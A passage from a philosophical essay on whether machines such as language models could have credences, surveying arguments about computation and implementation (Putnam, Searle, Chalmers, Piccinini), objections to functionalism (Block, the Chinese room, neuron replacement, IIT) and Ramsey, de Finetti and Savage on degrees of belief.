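Automata with inputs and outputs are harder to find in a rock, because a rock does not give the right outputs. But if we can match internal states freely, we can say that any system that does give them has whatever internal organisation we like, as long as that organisation would produce the same behaviour. *From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026) quotes Putnam's conclusion that functionalism, "if it were correct, would imply behaviourism". This seems to me the more worrying result for anyone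 interested in chatbots, which do give sensible answers, because free matching would always let us say that they have the right internal states too.

Searle made a similar claim about a wall in 1992. A wall contains so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements must have the same structure as WordStar, an early word processor. Searle accepted that a stricter definition of computation might rule this out, but thought a deeper problem would remain. Computation is the manipulation of symbols, and being a symbol is not a physical property like mass or charge, because a thing is a symbol only if somebody treats it as one. As he wrote in The New York Review of Books, "syntax is not intrinsic to physics". If so, we can decide to describe a brain as a computer, but we could never discover that it is one. The two arguments need different replies, and Preston explains that Searle considered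 the one about symbols more fundamental.

### Counterfactuals and separate parts

The obvious reply to Putnam is that a program covers more than one run. If the rain program had started with odds of 1:4, it would have gone through 1/5, 1/3 and 1/2. The table does not cover what the rock would have done in that case, since it matches only the three temperatures that occurred. Chalmers (1996) argues in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* that a system implements an automaton only if it would also have made the right transitions from states it was never in.

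This requirement is not quite strong enough, as Chalmers recognised. Suppose we attach a clock to the rock, and a dial that stays wherever we set it. When the dial is at its first setting, we match the clock's successive readings to 1/2, 2/3 and 4/5, and when it is at its second, to 1/5, 1/3 and 1/2. It is then true that if the dial had been at the second setting, the system would have gone through the second series. With enough settings we could cover every possible starting point, but the clock and dial would still not be doing any arithmetic.

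Chalmers's solution is to require each part of a computation to correspond to a separate part of the physical system. Suppose a program has two registers, each of which can hold any of ten values, and the next value of each register depends on both. There are 100 possible combinations. If we can match total states of the rock to these combinations freely, we can choose a different state for each one. But if each register has to correspond to its own part of the rock, we can choose only 20 physical states, ten for each part, and these must produce the right result for all 100 combinations. With 100 registers, we would choose 1,000 physical states, and they would have to work for all 10¹⁰⁰ combinations, which won't happen by chance in a rock.

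Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, replies that every open system still goes through the same series of states as a given run of a program, which is enough to create a problem for computational accounts of experience. He reasons that what someone feels now should not depend on what would have happened in a situation that never arose. This argument has some force for feelings but much less for credences. The difference between being 80% and 90% confident of rain consists largely in which bets one would accept and how one would respond to new evidence, even if nobody offers a bet and no evidence arrives, so a functionalist about credences should readily accept that counterfactuals count.

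### The mechanistic account

Chalmers's conditions exclude the rock, but they may still count too many systems as computing. Some cosmologists model galaxies as cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to a fixed rule. Unlike the table for the rock, this is a serious scientific description. The cosmologist decides how the cells correspond to regions of space before a computer calculates what happens next. Piccinini argues in *The Mind as Neural Software?* that if fitting such a description were enough for running a program, a galaxy would be running indefinitely many programs, because cosmologists could vary the size of the cells or the time steps. We need an account of computation that distinguishes what desktop computers do from what galaxies do.

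Piccinini therefore starts with mechanisms, which are sets of parts that have functions and together give the whole its capacities. A computing mechanism is one whose function is to turn strings of digits into other strings of digits according to a general rule. Digits here are states that fall into a finite number of types, and the mechanism responds in the same way to all digits of one type and differently to digits of another. They do not have to stand for numbers. A string is an ordered list of digits, and the order affects the result.

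Most things fail to meet at least one of these conditions. Hurricanes have no function. Stomachs have one, but it does not involve strings, since digestion is not precisely sensitive to the order of bites in a meal. A genuine random number generator produces strings of digits without following a rule. A pocket calculator meets all the conditions. If someone enters 21 divided by 7, it reliably produces 3, and it would have followed the same rule with other numbers.

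Running a program requires more than computing does. Calculators and many neural networks can compute without running one. A computer that runs a program physically contains it as a string of digits that determines which operations the processor performs, and an expert could retrieve that string and write it down. A processor that seems to run several programs at once is usually switching quickly between them. So there is a definite answer to which program a processor is running, and a wall is not running a word-processing program.

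Piccinini's account captures well what computer scientists mean by "computer". Its weak point is the notion of a function. He mentions several theories of functions without choosing between them, though he doubts that functions should depend on evolutionary history, partly because computers did not evolve. If functions depend instead on the goals of designers and users, a perfect duplicate of a chip would not compute anything if the duplicate had formed by accident. Many people will find this hard to believe, since its voltages would rise and fall exactly as they do in the original.

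Whether brains compute also becomes an open question. Neurons produce trains of all-or-none spikes, which look a bit like strings of digits, but *The Resilience of Computationalism* reports that mainstream studies have not found discrete time steps that matter to how neural systems function. Piccinini does not consider this decisive, since some digital networks lack such steps too. If brains turn out not to compute, however, then human credences are not computational states, and the restricted thesis is false of us. Bare functionalists could still attribute credences to machines, for the reason given above.

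### Computation without an observer

Two papers from 2026 take opposite sides on Searle's deeper argument. Both are mainly about consciousness, but their claims about computation apply more generally. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, Ma and Kanai (2026) argue that some computational properties belong to a system regardless of what anyone calls its states. A certain voltage in a transistor means "1" only by convention, but once engineers have connected the transistor to a circuit, that voltage opens a gate and changes what the circuit does next, whether or not anyone calls it "1".

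Ma and Kanai propose that a computational property must meet two conditions to be relevant to consciousness. It must stay the same under any renaming of the system's variables that doesn't change their behaviour, just as a triangle keeps its angles when we swap the axes of a graph. It must also consist in an organisation of variables that constrain one another, and this organisation must show up in the effects of intervening on them. Their example is a Hopfield network, a set of connected units that settles into one of several stored patterns. It returns to the same pattern after a small disturbance but settles into another after a larger one. A lookup table could give the same outputs for the same inputs, but changing its intermediate states would not produce similar effects. The second condition therefore prevents the slide from functionalism into behaviourism that Putnam described.

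We also have to decide how finely to describe the system. Ma and Kanai think the system's own dynamics can settle this too, and one of the measures they mention is effective information. Roughly, this is how much we can learn from a system's next state about the state we just put it in. For example, a device might have four states. From any of the first three, it moves at random to one of those three, and from the fourth it never moves. If we put it into each state equally often, its next state gives us 2 − ¾ log₂ 3, or about 0.81 bits of information. If we instead treat the first three states as one, the device has two states, and each always leads to itself. When we put it into each of these two equally often, its next state gives us a full bit. The device's dynamics therefore make the coarser description more informative.

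But somebody had to choose the four states. Ma and Kanai concede that a scientist must decide where the system ends, which quantities to consider and which interventions to allow, and that nothing inside the system determines these choices. They reply that such choices can turn out to be wrong. If we divide up a circuit badly, our predictions about what happens when we interfere with it will fail, whereas no experiment could show that we were wrong to call a voltage "1".

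On the other side, Bishop and Nasuto argue that computational descriptions always need an outside interpreter, or "mapmaker". Their target is the mechanistic account. They agree that it limits which descriptions we can give, and that evolution may limit them further, but they think that the physical facts and the evolutionary history still leave several incompatible descriptions open. Their main example is a logic gate with two inputs:

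| Voltages in | Voltage out | If 5 V means "true" | If 0 V means "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V, 0 V | 0 V | false, false → false | true, true → true |
| 0 V, 5 V | 0 V | false, true → false | true, false → true |
| 5 V, 0 V | 0 V | true, false → false | false, true → true |
| 5 V, 5 V | 5 V | true, true → true | false, false → false |

The gate computes "and" if 5 volts means "true", but the same gate computes "or" if 0 volts means "true". Bishop and Nasuto therefore conclude that what it computes depends on the observer.

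The last two columns give different names to a single pattern, in which the output is high only when both inputs are high. Functionalists care about the pattern, which is the same under either set of names. The example is therefore a problem only for someone who thinks that a system's credences depend on which voltage we call "true".

Bishop and Nasuto also point out, more convincingly, that the choice of threshold between high and low matters. Suppose a gate works with three voltage ranges (low, middle and high). Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise. If we group low and middle together, the output is high only when both inputs are, so the gate computes "and". If we group middle and high together, the output is in the upper group whenever at least one input is, so it computes "or". Unlike swapping the names "high" and "low", this changes which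 voltages are grouped together, and both groupings give correct predictions about what the gate would do with any inputs. Shagrir (2006), in *Why we view the brain as a computer*, concludes more generally that very simple devices implement very different automata at the same time, even on strict accounts of implementation.

The gate really does have both patterns, just as a country has both roads and rivers whichever we choose to put on a map, so I don't think it follows that computation depends on the observer. It does follow that a system may perform more than one computation. Shagrir raises the possibility that one physical system could in this way have two minds. The corresponding worry for credences, which also arose with Lewis's method, is that two equally good candidates for a system's credence might conflict. Nobody has shown that this happens in any system complicated enough to be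 a serious candidate for having credences, and Bishop and Nasuto themselves note that the number of consistent interpretations falls as a system becomes more complex.

### What this means for an engineered chip

A computer chip is an easier case than a rock or a brain. Its designers decided which voltages would count as high and which as low, and they built each component to respond accordingly. In one long-established family of chips, a component has to treat anything below 0.8 volts as low and anything above 2 volts as high, and signals are in between only while they are switching. We have good reason to prefer this grouping of voltages to others, because the next component in line responds to it. The chip also has separate parts, it would have behaved correctly with other inputs, and on almost any theory of functions, its function is to compute. It therefore meets both Chalmers's conditions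 and Piccinini's.

Bishop and Nasuto could reply that the chip's computational organisation came from its engineers, who are the sort of outside interpreters they have in mind. It did, but it does not still depend on the engineers' intentions, since the chip would go on switching in the same way until the power failed even if every engineer disappeared tomorrow. Bishop and Nasuto also claim that nothing matters to such a system, because it does not have to keep itself alive. This is a claim about what minds require, and it could be correct even if there is a plain fact about what the chip computes.

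For a language model, however, we are most interested in organisation that engineers did not build in. They designed the chip to do arithmetic and wrote a program that multiplies and adds long lists of numbers, but nobody wrote a part of that program to be confident that Fincher directed *Fight Club*. If some state of the model plays that role, it does so because of the values that billions of numbers acquired in training, and researchers have to find it by looking for a pattern in the model's activity. They are then matching physical states to credences again, and a flexible enough method could find a credence of 4/5 almost anywhere, as we did with the rock. To guard against this, they can fix the matching in advance, test it on questions not used to construct it, and check that changing the state matched to a credence changes the model's answers as a change in confidence should.

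## Do the objections to functionalism apply to every kind of mental state?

If a state in a machine passed all these checks, a functionalist about credences would conclude that the machine was confident of something. The classic objections to functionalism could also challenge this conclusion, because they describe systems that seem to have the right organisation but no mind. Some of these systems seem to lack conscious experience, and others seem to lack understanding or thought. An objection that works for pain may therefore not work for credences, so we have to ask what each objection would show a system to lack if it succeeded.

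### A nation organised like a mind

Block imagines a body that looks human but has a hollow head. Inside, nerves from the sense organs lead to a bank of lights, buttons control the muscles, and a crowd of little men operates the system. A card on the wall shows a letter, which stands for the current state in a machine table that describes you. One man might press button 191 and change the card to "M" whenever the card shows "G" and light 17 goes on. Each man handles one entry in the table, so together they give the body your functional organisation.

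In the better-known version, the government of China persuades a billion citizens to do these jobs for an hour. They communicate by two-way radio, and satellites display the letter so that everyone can see it. Later writers often have each person play the part of a single neuron. If someone steps on the body's foot, the system enters the state that functionalists identify with pain. Block thinks we have reason to doubt that the system has any mental states, and especially that there is anything it is like to be that system. If it feels nothing while it is in that state, then the state is not pain.

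Slowness seems a weak reason for functionalists to deny that the nation has a mind. We might one day meet intelligent beings whose conversations we could follow only with time-lapse photography, and it would be odd to deny that they had minds because of their speed. Functionalists could also stipulate that nothing with a mind has parts that themselves have minds, as Putnam did to exclude swarms of bees. Block replies by imagining tiny people in a distant part of the universe who fly spaceships the size of our elementary particles, in formations that behave exactly like carbon and oxygen. If you moved there and ate the local food, after a few years your body would consist mainly of spaceships, and you would presumably still think and feel.

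A more promising reply is that grey tissue does not obviously seem capable of experience either. Block accepts this, but points out that we know from our own case that brains can have experiences, and we have no such knowledge about crowds with radios. The crowd's designers also set out to copy us, so we can explain why the body winces without supposing that it is in pain.

Block concludes that beliefs seem to depend on functional organisation in a way that the felt qualities of experience do not. He imagines identical twins, one of whom has had colour-inverting lenses since birth. Both grow up calling grass green and fire hydrants red. By the age of 21 they may be functionally equivalent, even though grass looks to one of them the way hydrants look to the other. It is hard to construct a similar case for belief. Suppose Ann is 90% confident that it will rain and 10% confident that her train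 will be late, while Ben's confidence is the other way round. Ann takes an umbrella and Ben leaves home early. Even if neither did anything today, one would accept some bet that the other would refuse, so they are not functionally equivalent.

Block goes further and allows that a system run by little men could have propositional attitudes. Psychologists may discover that remembering something is having stored a sentence that expresses it. If so, and one of the little men has stored such a sentence, we may have reason to say that the system remembers what the sentence expresses.

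This concession covers only a system of which every true theory in scientific psychology is true. Block sees no reason to attribute any mental states to a crowd that matches us only in the platitudes of common sense, so someone who defines credences by those platitudes, as Lewis would, cannot simply rely on the concession. The case of Ann and Ben does not solve this problem, because it shows only that two people with different credences must differ functionally. It does not rule out a functional duplicate of Ann with no credences at all. Still, Block's reason for special doubt about the nation is that it may feel nothing, and that is not by itself a reason to think it has no opinion about the weather.

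### Replacing neurons one at a time

The most influential reply on behalf of machine experience comes from a 1995 paper by Chalmers. Suppose a surgeon replaces one of your neurons with a chip that responds to the same signals in the same way. You notice nothing. The surgeon then replaces the other neurons one by one until your whole brain is silicon. Your behaviour and your organisation, down to the level of single neurons, are unchanged.

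If the silicon brain has no experiences, they must have disappeared either suddenly or gradually as the neurons were replaced. If they disappeared suddenly, replacing a single neuron made the difference between a full conscious life and none. If they faded, at some point you would look at a bright red football shirt, have only a faint pinkish experience, and sincerely insist that the red was as vivid as ever. Some people blinded by brain damage also insist that they can see, but they walk into furniture and make up excuses for it, whereas you would be rational and attentive and still completely wrong about what you were experiencing. Chalmers finds both outcomes so implausible that he concludes that experience probably survives the whole procedure. Since we could replace the chips with citizens carrying radios, it would probably survive in Block's nation as well.

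This is a strong argument, though not a proof. Someone who is convinced that experience depends on living cells can accept that such an unusual operation would have the strange result of making experience fade. The argument also applies only to systems that copy a brain neuron by neuron, which no language model does.

In 1992 Searle imagined a different outcome, in which the patient realises with horror that everything is going dark but hears their own voice say that they can see perfectly well. Chalmers replied that this patient would have acquired a new belief, "I am going blind", and that nothing in the brain could be this belief, because every part is doing what it did before. Chalmers therefore assumes that the patient's beliefs stay the same as long as the organisation does. This is close to functionalism about credences, so neuron replacement is a poor argument for that view. But his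 reply does show that one of the main defences of functionalism about experience relies on functionalism about belief as the safer claim.

### The Chinese room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle 1980) has a different target. In the 1970s, Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about simple stories. In one such story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out without paying. People asked whether he ate it will say no, although the story doesn't say so. Schank's programs could give similar answers, and some researchers took this to mean that the computer understood the story.

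Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines sitting in a locked room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He receives more Chinese symbols, along with English rules for matching symbols by shape and handing certain ones back. The people outside call the symbols they send in a story and questions about it, and they call the symbols he returns answers. With good enough rules, the answers are as good as a native speaker's. Searle does everything a computer would do if it ran those rules as a program, yet he does not understand a word of Chinese. He concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

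Searle's argument is mainly about intentionality, the feature of mental states by which they are about things, rather than about feelings. Credences have this feature too, since anyone who is 80% confident must be 80% confident of something. In the same paper, Searle ridicules the suggestion that a thermostat has beliefs, partly because real beliefs can be strong or weak. If the argument succeeds, no system has credences just because it carries out the right computation, and the restricted thesis is false. Functionalism without computationalism might survive, because Searle thinks that understanding depends on the causal powers of the brain and leaves open whether some other material could have them.

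The best-known answer is the systems reply, according to which Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle responds that if he memorised all of this and worked outdoors, the whole system would be in him, and he would still not understand Chinese.

Suppose the Chinese notes in Searle's thought experiment are reports about a river, and the questions ask how likely it is to flood. As reports of heavy rain arrive, Searle follows the rules and changes some figures he has memorised, and his answers rise from 20% to 80%. Meanwhile, he has read in an English newspaper that the river is nearly dry. If we ask him in English, he says 5%, and if we ask in Chinese, he writes 80%. One set of states in his head responds to the reports and another to the newspaper. Searle is not 80% confident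 of a flood, but that doesn't settle whether the first set of states amounts to a separate credence.

One of Searle's two further responses is that if a program and the right answers are enough for a mind, then his stomach might have one too, since it also processes information at some level of description. This is not very convincing for credences, because a functionalist requires a state that strengthens with evidence for a proposition and affects the system's other opinions and choices, and nobody has found such a state in a stomach.

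Searle's other response to the systems reply is more serious. The part of him that speaks English knows that the word "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, whereas the Chinese part knows only that some squiggles follow others. This raises the question of what makes the memorised figures about a river rather than about nothing. Defenders of the robot reply would connect the program to a camera and mechanical limbs, so that its symbols had causes and effects in the world. Searle answers that he would only receive more symbols, and would have no idea that some of them came from a camera. But if the systems reply is right, it doesn't matter what Searle knows. Whether the connections would be enough to give the symbols content depends on what gives any symbol its content, which is a separate dispute.

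A final reply is that a better program would simulate every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle then imagines a man turning valves on a network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, until Chinese answers come out. He finds it absurd that the man and the pipes could together understand Chinese. Many readers will agree, but this is the same kind of reaction that we have to Block's nation, and neuron replacement is a reason to distrust it. So Searle has not refuted computationalism about credences, but he has shown that its defenders need an account of what credences are about, even if they restrict the view to credences.

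### A machine with every reply in store

Readers of Searle's story may picture the rules as a phrase book that pairs each question with an answer. Nobody should think a phrase book understands anything, but the reason has nothing to do with whether programs in general can understand. Block explains the reason in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) by describing a machine that can pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and has to say which is which.

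Suppose the test lasts an hour. Only a finite number of conversations can be typed in that time, so a big enough team could in principle list all those in which one side's contributions are sensible. They might base that side on how one of them thinks his Aunt Bertha would reply. After each sentence the judge types, the machine finds the listed conversations that match the whole exchange so far, picks one at random and prints its next line. If the judge could choose from just 1,000 sentences at each turn, the machine would need 10⁶⁰ replies for the twentieth turn alone, and the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. Nobody will ever build this machine, but that doesn't affect Block's point, which is about what intelligence is. The machine would have, in his words, "the intelligence of a toaster", even though it would reply sensibly to anything the judge typed.

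All the intelligence the machine displays belongs to its programmers. Block compares the machine to a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once. Jones uses each grandmaster's moves against the other, so he plays brilliantly without any skill of his own.

Unlike the nation of China, this machine is meant to lack thought, whether or not it feels anything, so the example does bear on credences. If someone asks the machine how sure it is that Fincher directed *Fight Club*, it may well print "75%", but only because a programmer chose that reply. Behaviourists would have trouble explaining why this is not the machine's own confidence, while functionalists can say that the machine has no inner state of the right kind.

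Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, detect this difference by interfering with a system's inner states, the same test that distinguishes a Hopfield network from a lookup table. We can try it on the program that doubles the odds of rain with each new piece of evidence. After the first piece, its credence is 2/3. If we then change the odds from 2:1 to 1:2, the next piece of evidence brings them to 1:1, and the program answers 1/2. In a table of stored answers, we can change the first answer from 2/3 to 1/3, but the next one will still be 4/5, because the stored answers don't depend on one another.

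Functionalists can overlook this difference if they define functional states carelessly. Kanai and Ma themselves previously defined a functional state by the outputs it would lead to for every possible series of inputs. By that definition, the program and the table are in the same states. Kanai and Ma now include in their definition the effects of interventions on a system's internal parts.

We can deny that looking up stored replies is thinking without requiring all thinkers to work in the same way. Block imagines Martians who behave just like us but whose psychology differs from ours as one engineer's design might differ from another's. They might translate sentences into a logical language before drawing inferences, where we draw inferences in English. It would be chauvinist to call them unintelligent for that reason. A machine's intelligence would also be its own, even though the machine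 was designed, if its designers gave it general methods for learning and solving problems.

Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that Block's machine is unintelligent but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processing. The machine says only what others have already told it to say, like a suitor reciting romantic lines that a friend is whispering to him. This saves behaviourism only if "behaviour" includes where the words came from, because someone who heard only the words could not tell the suitor from a poet without investigating how he produced them.

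### Living bodies and physical causes

Some theorists think that a machine could perform all the right computations and still not be conscious, because consciousness needs a living body or a particular physical make-up. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) reviews many such views. One co-author, the neuroscientist Anil Seth, thinks that consciousness is rooted in how the brain regulates the body. To keep an animal alive, its brain has to predict and control things like heart rate and blood sugar, and Seth holds that feelings are the brain's perceptions of these internal conditions. A chatbot has no comparable conditions to keep within safe limits.

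The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith suggests that experience may be unified partly by the large-scale rhythms that spread through the brain as charged particles move in and around its cells. An ordinary digital chip has nothing like these rhythms. Block has more recently taken seriously what he calls the "meat hypothesis", that consciousness depends on functional roles and also on the biological mechanisms that play those roles in us. He points to comb jellies, which seem to have an almost entirely electrical nervous system at one stage of life. They are not strong candidates for consciousness, whereas some animals whose neurons communicate chemically are. This is only weak evidence for the hypothesis, because comb jellies differ from mammals in so many other ways.

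Integrated information theory (IIT) is more exact. Its defenders use a quantity, Φ, to measure how much a physical system affects itself as a whole, beyond what its parts do separately. Φ is roughly what we lose when we divide the system in the least damaging way. Chandaria and colleagues describe a comparison between a network of four units that feed back into one another and a computer of 117 units that always gives the same outputs as the network. The network's Φ is 391.25 and the computer's is below 6. According to IIT, the two therefore differ greatly in consciousness, although no test of their behaviour could tell them apart.

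Functionalists can answer that keeping a body alive may just be how consciousness happened to evolve. Kanai and Ma add that the objector has to say which structure the machine lacks. If the missing ingredient is a pattern of feedback or self-regulation, engineers could perhaps build a machine that had it. Seth's critics and defenders could still argue about whether that machine would have to be alive, but their dispute would not threaten functionalism. If the missing ingredient is chemistry itself, functionalism about consciousness is false. No existing experiment decides between these possibilities.

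None of these reasons has much to do with credences. Hunger plausibly feels as it does because it helps keep us alive, but being fairly sure who directed a film regulates nothing in the body. IIT's measure seems equally irrelevant. We could rebuild the rain program as a chain of separate components, each of which works out the new odds once and passes them to the next. The chain would have a Φ of zero because it has no feedback. Yet the odds at each step would still depend on the evidence and determine the later odds, and if we altered them halfway along, the final answer would change as it should. The chain would therefore keep this part of what we want from a credence, whether or not it could be conscious. Biological views would threaten functionalism about credences only if, as Searle believes, thought also depends on the brain's causal powers, or if nothing without experience could think.

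### Simulated storms and simulated calculations

A simulated storm does not make the computer wet, and one objection to functionalism is that a simulated brain likewise would not produce a mind. Chandaria and colleagues reply that some things survive simulation and others do not. Software that simulates a pocket calculator really adds numbers, and digital money can buy real dinners, but simulated food feeds nobody. A simulation keeps a thing's abstract pattern and leaves out its material. Storms consist partly of water and moving air, which the simulation leaves out, whereas addition consists in the pattern, so nothing important is lost. The comparison with storms therefore supports the objection only if minds also depend on their material, and it gives no evidence that they do.

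Some sceptics reject even the calculator example. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, those who hold that computers only simulate thought may add that computers only simulate calculation too. On the mechanistic account of computation, this is a mistake, because an ordinary calculator meets all the conditions for computing. If calculation required understanding the numbers, the example would fail, but most of what we say about calculators would also be false.

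A credence seems more like a calculation, which a simulation can actually carry out, than like a storm, which it can only depict. Suppose a program simulates a weather forecaster, including the inner states that lead to the forecasts, and we connect it to a real barometer and let it control the sprinklers on a real farm. When the pressure drops, one of its states changes, its estimate of the harvest changes as a result, and the sprinklers turn on. A simulated storm produces no real wind or rain, but it is hard to name any effect of the forecaster's confidence that the program merely depicts. A critic might say that the program feels nothing or does not understand what rain is, but those are the earlier objections, and calling the program a simulation adds nothing to them.

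The answer is less clear if the clouds, the barometer and the farm are also simulated. Kanai and Ma point out that simulated water can make a simulated body float and dissolve simulated salt, while the computer stays dry. Similarly, a simulated forecaster might be confident of simulated rain. Bare and computational functionalists may disagree about whether it could also have a credence about real rain, as they may about the program on a sealed server.

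A printed table can give a real forecast of 80%, just as a guess can give the right answer to a sum, so producing forecasts is not enough for having credences. A simulation that reproduced only a forecaster's numbers would have no better claim to credences than Block's machine. A simulated credence is a real credence if playing a certain role is what makes a state a credence, and if the simulation has states that play that role. The first condition is functionalism about credences, so the comparison with a calculator can't support that view without assuming it, though it does show that "it's only a simulation" is not an argument against it.

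### Which level of organisation matters?

Functionalists agree that organisation matters, but they do not agree about how much detail to include. Two computers may sort the same list of names by different methods, and two more may use the same method on different hardware. Whether they are "doing the same thing" depends on how finely we describe them. Chandaria and colleagues use this idea to arrange theories of consciousness on five levels, from the least detailed description to the most:

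| Level | What the description includes | A view that locates consciousness here |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Behavioural | Inputs and outputs | Behaviourism |
| 2. Computational | The algorithm that turns inputs into outputs | Global workspace theory: information becomes conscious when a system broadcasts it widely to its specialised parts |
| 3. Causal structure | How the physical parts constrain one another | Integrated information theory |
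| 4. Organismic | How the system maintains and regulates itself | Seth's theory |
| 5. Organism and environment | How the system's actions change what it senses | Alva Noë's theory, on which seeing a tomato involves knowing how its look would change as one moved |

Chandaria and colleagues call a theory at any of these levels broadly functionalist, as long as different materials could in principle provide the organisation. Some theorists add that only certain materials will do, which Chandaria and colleagues treat as a further restriction on a level rather than a sixth level. So IIT and some versions of Seth's view, which people often present as rivals of functionalism, conflict only with the claim that the second level is enough.

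That claim is computational functionalism about consciousness. Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues adopted it as a working hypothesis, without trying to prove it, in a 2023 report, *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*. They derived 14 indicators of consciousness from scientific theories such as global workspace theory and looked for them in existing AI systems. They found no strong candidate for consciousness, but also no obvious technical barrier to building one. Anyone who rejects the hypothesis can also reject their method of assessing machines.

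Chandaria and colleagues instead divide their confidence among the levels. For each level, they multiply the probability that it is the one that matters by the probability that the system has the organisation required there, then add up the results. As a simplified example with made-up numbers, suppose two researchers agree that a chatbot has a 60% chance of having the right computations and no chance of having the right bodily regulation. The first gives 80% to the computational level and 20% to the organismic level, and gets 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%. The second reverses the weights and gets 12%. In the illustrative assessments that Chandaria and colleagues give for current language models, the results run from below 1% to about 80%. This range shows how much the results depend on the assumptions, and is not a measurement of how likely the models are to be conscious.

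In *Agnosticism about Artificial Consciousness*, the philosopher Tom McClelland argues that we should not choose between the assumptions. What we know about consciousness comes from studying living organisms, in which a certain kind of organisation always occurs together with a certain kind of biology. We therefore cannot tell from the evidence which of the two a machine would need to be conscious. On this view, both those who expect conscious machines and those who rule them out are going beyond the evidence.

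The level that matters for credences need not be the one that matters for consciousness. Block's machine shows that matching behaviour is not enough. The organismic level seems to include too much, since nobody has given a reason why being 80% confident of rain should require a metabolism. The computational level is the natural choice, although a bare functionalist who defines credences partly in terms of real rain and real umbrellas will want to include some of the system's relations to its environment. McClelland's agnosticism does not automatically extend to this choice. We have no agreed way to check whether a machine feels anything, but if a credence is whatever plays a certain role, and we can say what that role is, we can check whether something in the machine plays it.

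## What role must a state play to be a credence?

Philosophers first described this role in the 1920s, while trying to explain what probability is. The idea that probability involves belief was old, but nobody had a good account of what it means to be, say, two-thirds sure of something. Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti in Italy each worked one out. According to *The subjective theory*, Ramsey wrote "Truth and Probability" in 1926, but it was not published until 1931, after he had died at 26. De Finetti had a complete exposition by April 1928 and published first, in 1930.

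### Feelings and bets

Ramsey rejected the suggestion that the degree of a belief is the intensity of a feeling of conviction that comes with it. He thought it would be hard to put numbers on such feelings, but his main objection was that the suggestion is false, because we often feel nothing about the things we are surest of. You may feel excited about your team's match on Saturday and feel nothing about the floor holding your weight, even though you are more confident that the floor will hold than that your team will win.

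Dogramaci (2016), in *Knowing Our Degrees of Belief*, accepts this but denies that it rules out introspection, because the brain might have a mechanism that reliably detects its own degrees of belief without any special feeling. Ramsey's argument shows that a credence is not the strength of a feeling, but a creature with no feelings at all might still be unable to have credences for some other reason.

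Ramsey proposed instead that the degree of a belief is one of its causal properties, roughly "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it". De Finetti made the connection with action exact by defining credences in terms of bets. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise. If you would pay up to 80 cents for the ticket, and would sell it for 80 cents or more, your credence in rain is 0.8.

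Money is an imperfect unit for this purpose, because an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has a lot of them. Ramsey therefore measured how much a person wants each outcome, which decision theorists call its utility. Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, writes the resulting formula like this, where U is utility:

credence in rain = (U(ticket) − U($0)) / (U($1) − U($0))

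If getting nothing is at 10 on Sally's scale, the ticket is at 14 and the dollar is at 16, then the ticket is two-thirds of the way from nothing to the dollar, so her credence in rain is 2/3.

To find Sally's utilities without already knowing her credences, we can follow Ramsey and start with something that she doesn't care about in itself and considers as likely as not. Suppose she prefers tea to coffee, but has no preference between "tea if the coin lands heads, coffee if tails" and "coffee if heads, tea if tails". Then she must think heads and tails equally likely, and we can use the coin to measure her desires. If she would be equally happy with juice for certain or with a toss of the coin for tea or coffee, juice is halfway between them on her utility scale. With enough comparisons of this kind we can fill in the whole scale, and then use it to measure her credence in rain.

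### Savage's theorem

The American statistician Leonard Savage gave the best-known version of this result in 1954. He started with states of the world, such as rain or sun, and outcomes, such as getting wet. An act is anything that leads to a particular outcome in each state. Savage proved that a person's preferences among acts fix her credences if they meet certain conditions, which are roughly these:

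- She can compare any two acts, and if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- If two acts have the same result in some state, that result makes no difference to which of them she prefers. If two bets both pay nothing when it snows, for example, she can ignore snow when choosing between them. Savage called this the sure-thing principle.
- How she ranks outcomes does not depend on which state she gets them in, and which event she would rather bet on does not depend on the size of the prize.
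- She isn't indifferent between everything.
- She has preferences about every possible way of pairing states with outcomes, however strange, and she can divide the states as finely as she likes.

If all this is true of her, there is exactly one set of probabilities for the states, and one scale of utilities (apart from the choice of zero and unit), on which she always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. To find an act's expected utility, we multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results.

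Nobody meets the last condition, but we need something like it because a small set of preferences is compatible with too many different credences. Suppose the only bet Sally has any attitude towards costs 50 cents and pays a dollar if it rains. If she wants it, her credence in rain is above 0.5, but it could be 0.6 or 0.9.

Even for someone who met every condition, the theorem covers only credences that obey the laws of probability and combine with utilities in the standard way. Suppose Sally would pay 49 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and 51 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't, and that she values each extra cent equally. We could say that her credences are 0.49 and 0.51. Or we could say that they are 0.7 and about 0.71, and that she multiplies each prize by the square of her credence. Both descriptions predict the same prices. Dogramaci reports that several critics have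 objected in this way that the theorem shows only that we can describe someone as having certain credences, not that she really has them.

### Why a credence needs an inner state

This complaint does not trouble behaviourists about credences. If credences are only numbers we derive from Sally's choices, there is no further fact about which ones she really has. Mentalists think credences are real inner states that help cause her choices. For them the complaint is serious, because two descriptions could predict the same choices when only one is true of what is going on inside her.

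In *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, Lennertz (2025) doubts that Ramsey or de Finetti held a view as extreme as behaviourism, though both are easy to read that way. Elliott points out that Ramsey uses causal language throughout his 1926 paper and treats beliefs as separate from preferences, which they help to produce. However, in his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey replaced this psychological reading of probability with one on which probability is a condition for consistently acting to maximise expected utility.

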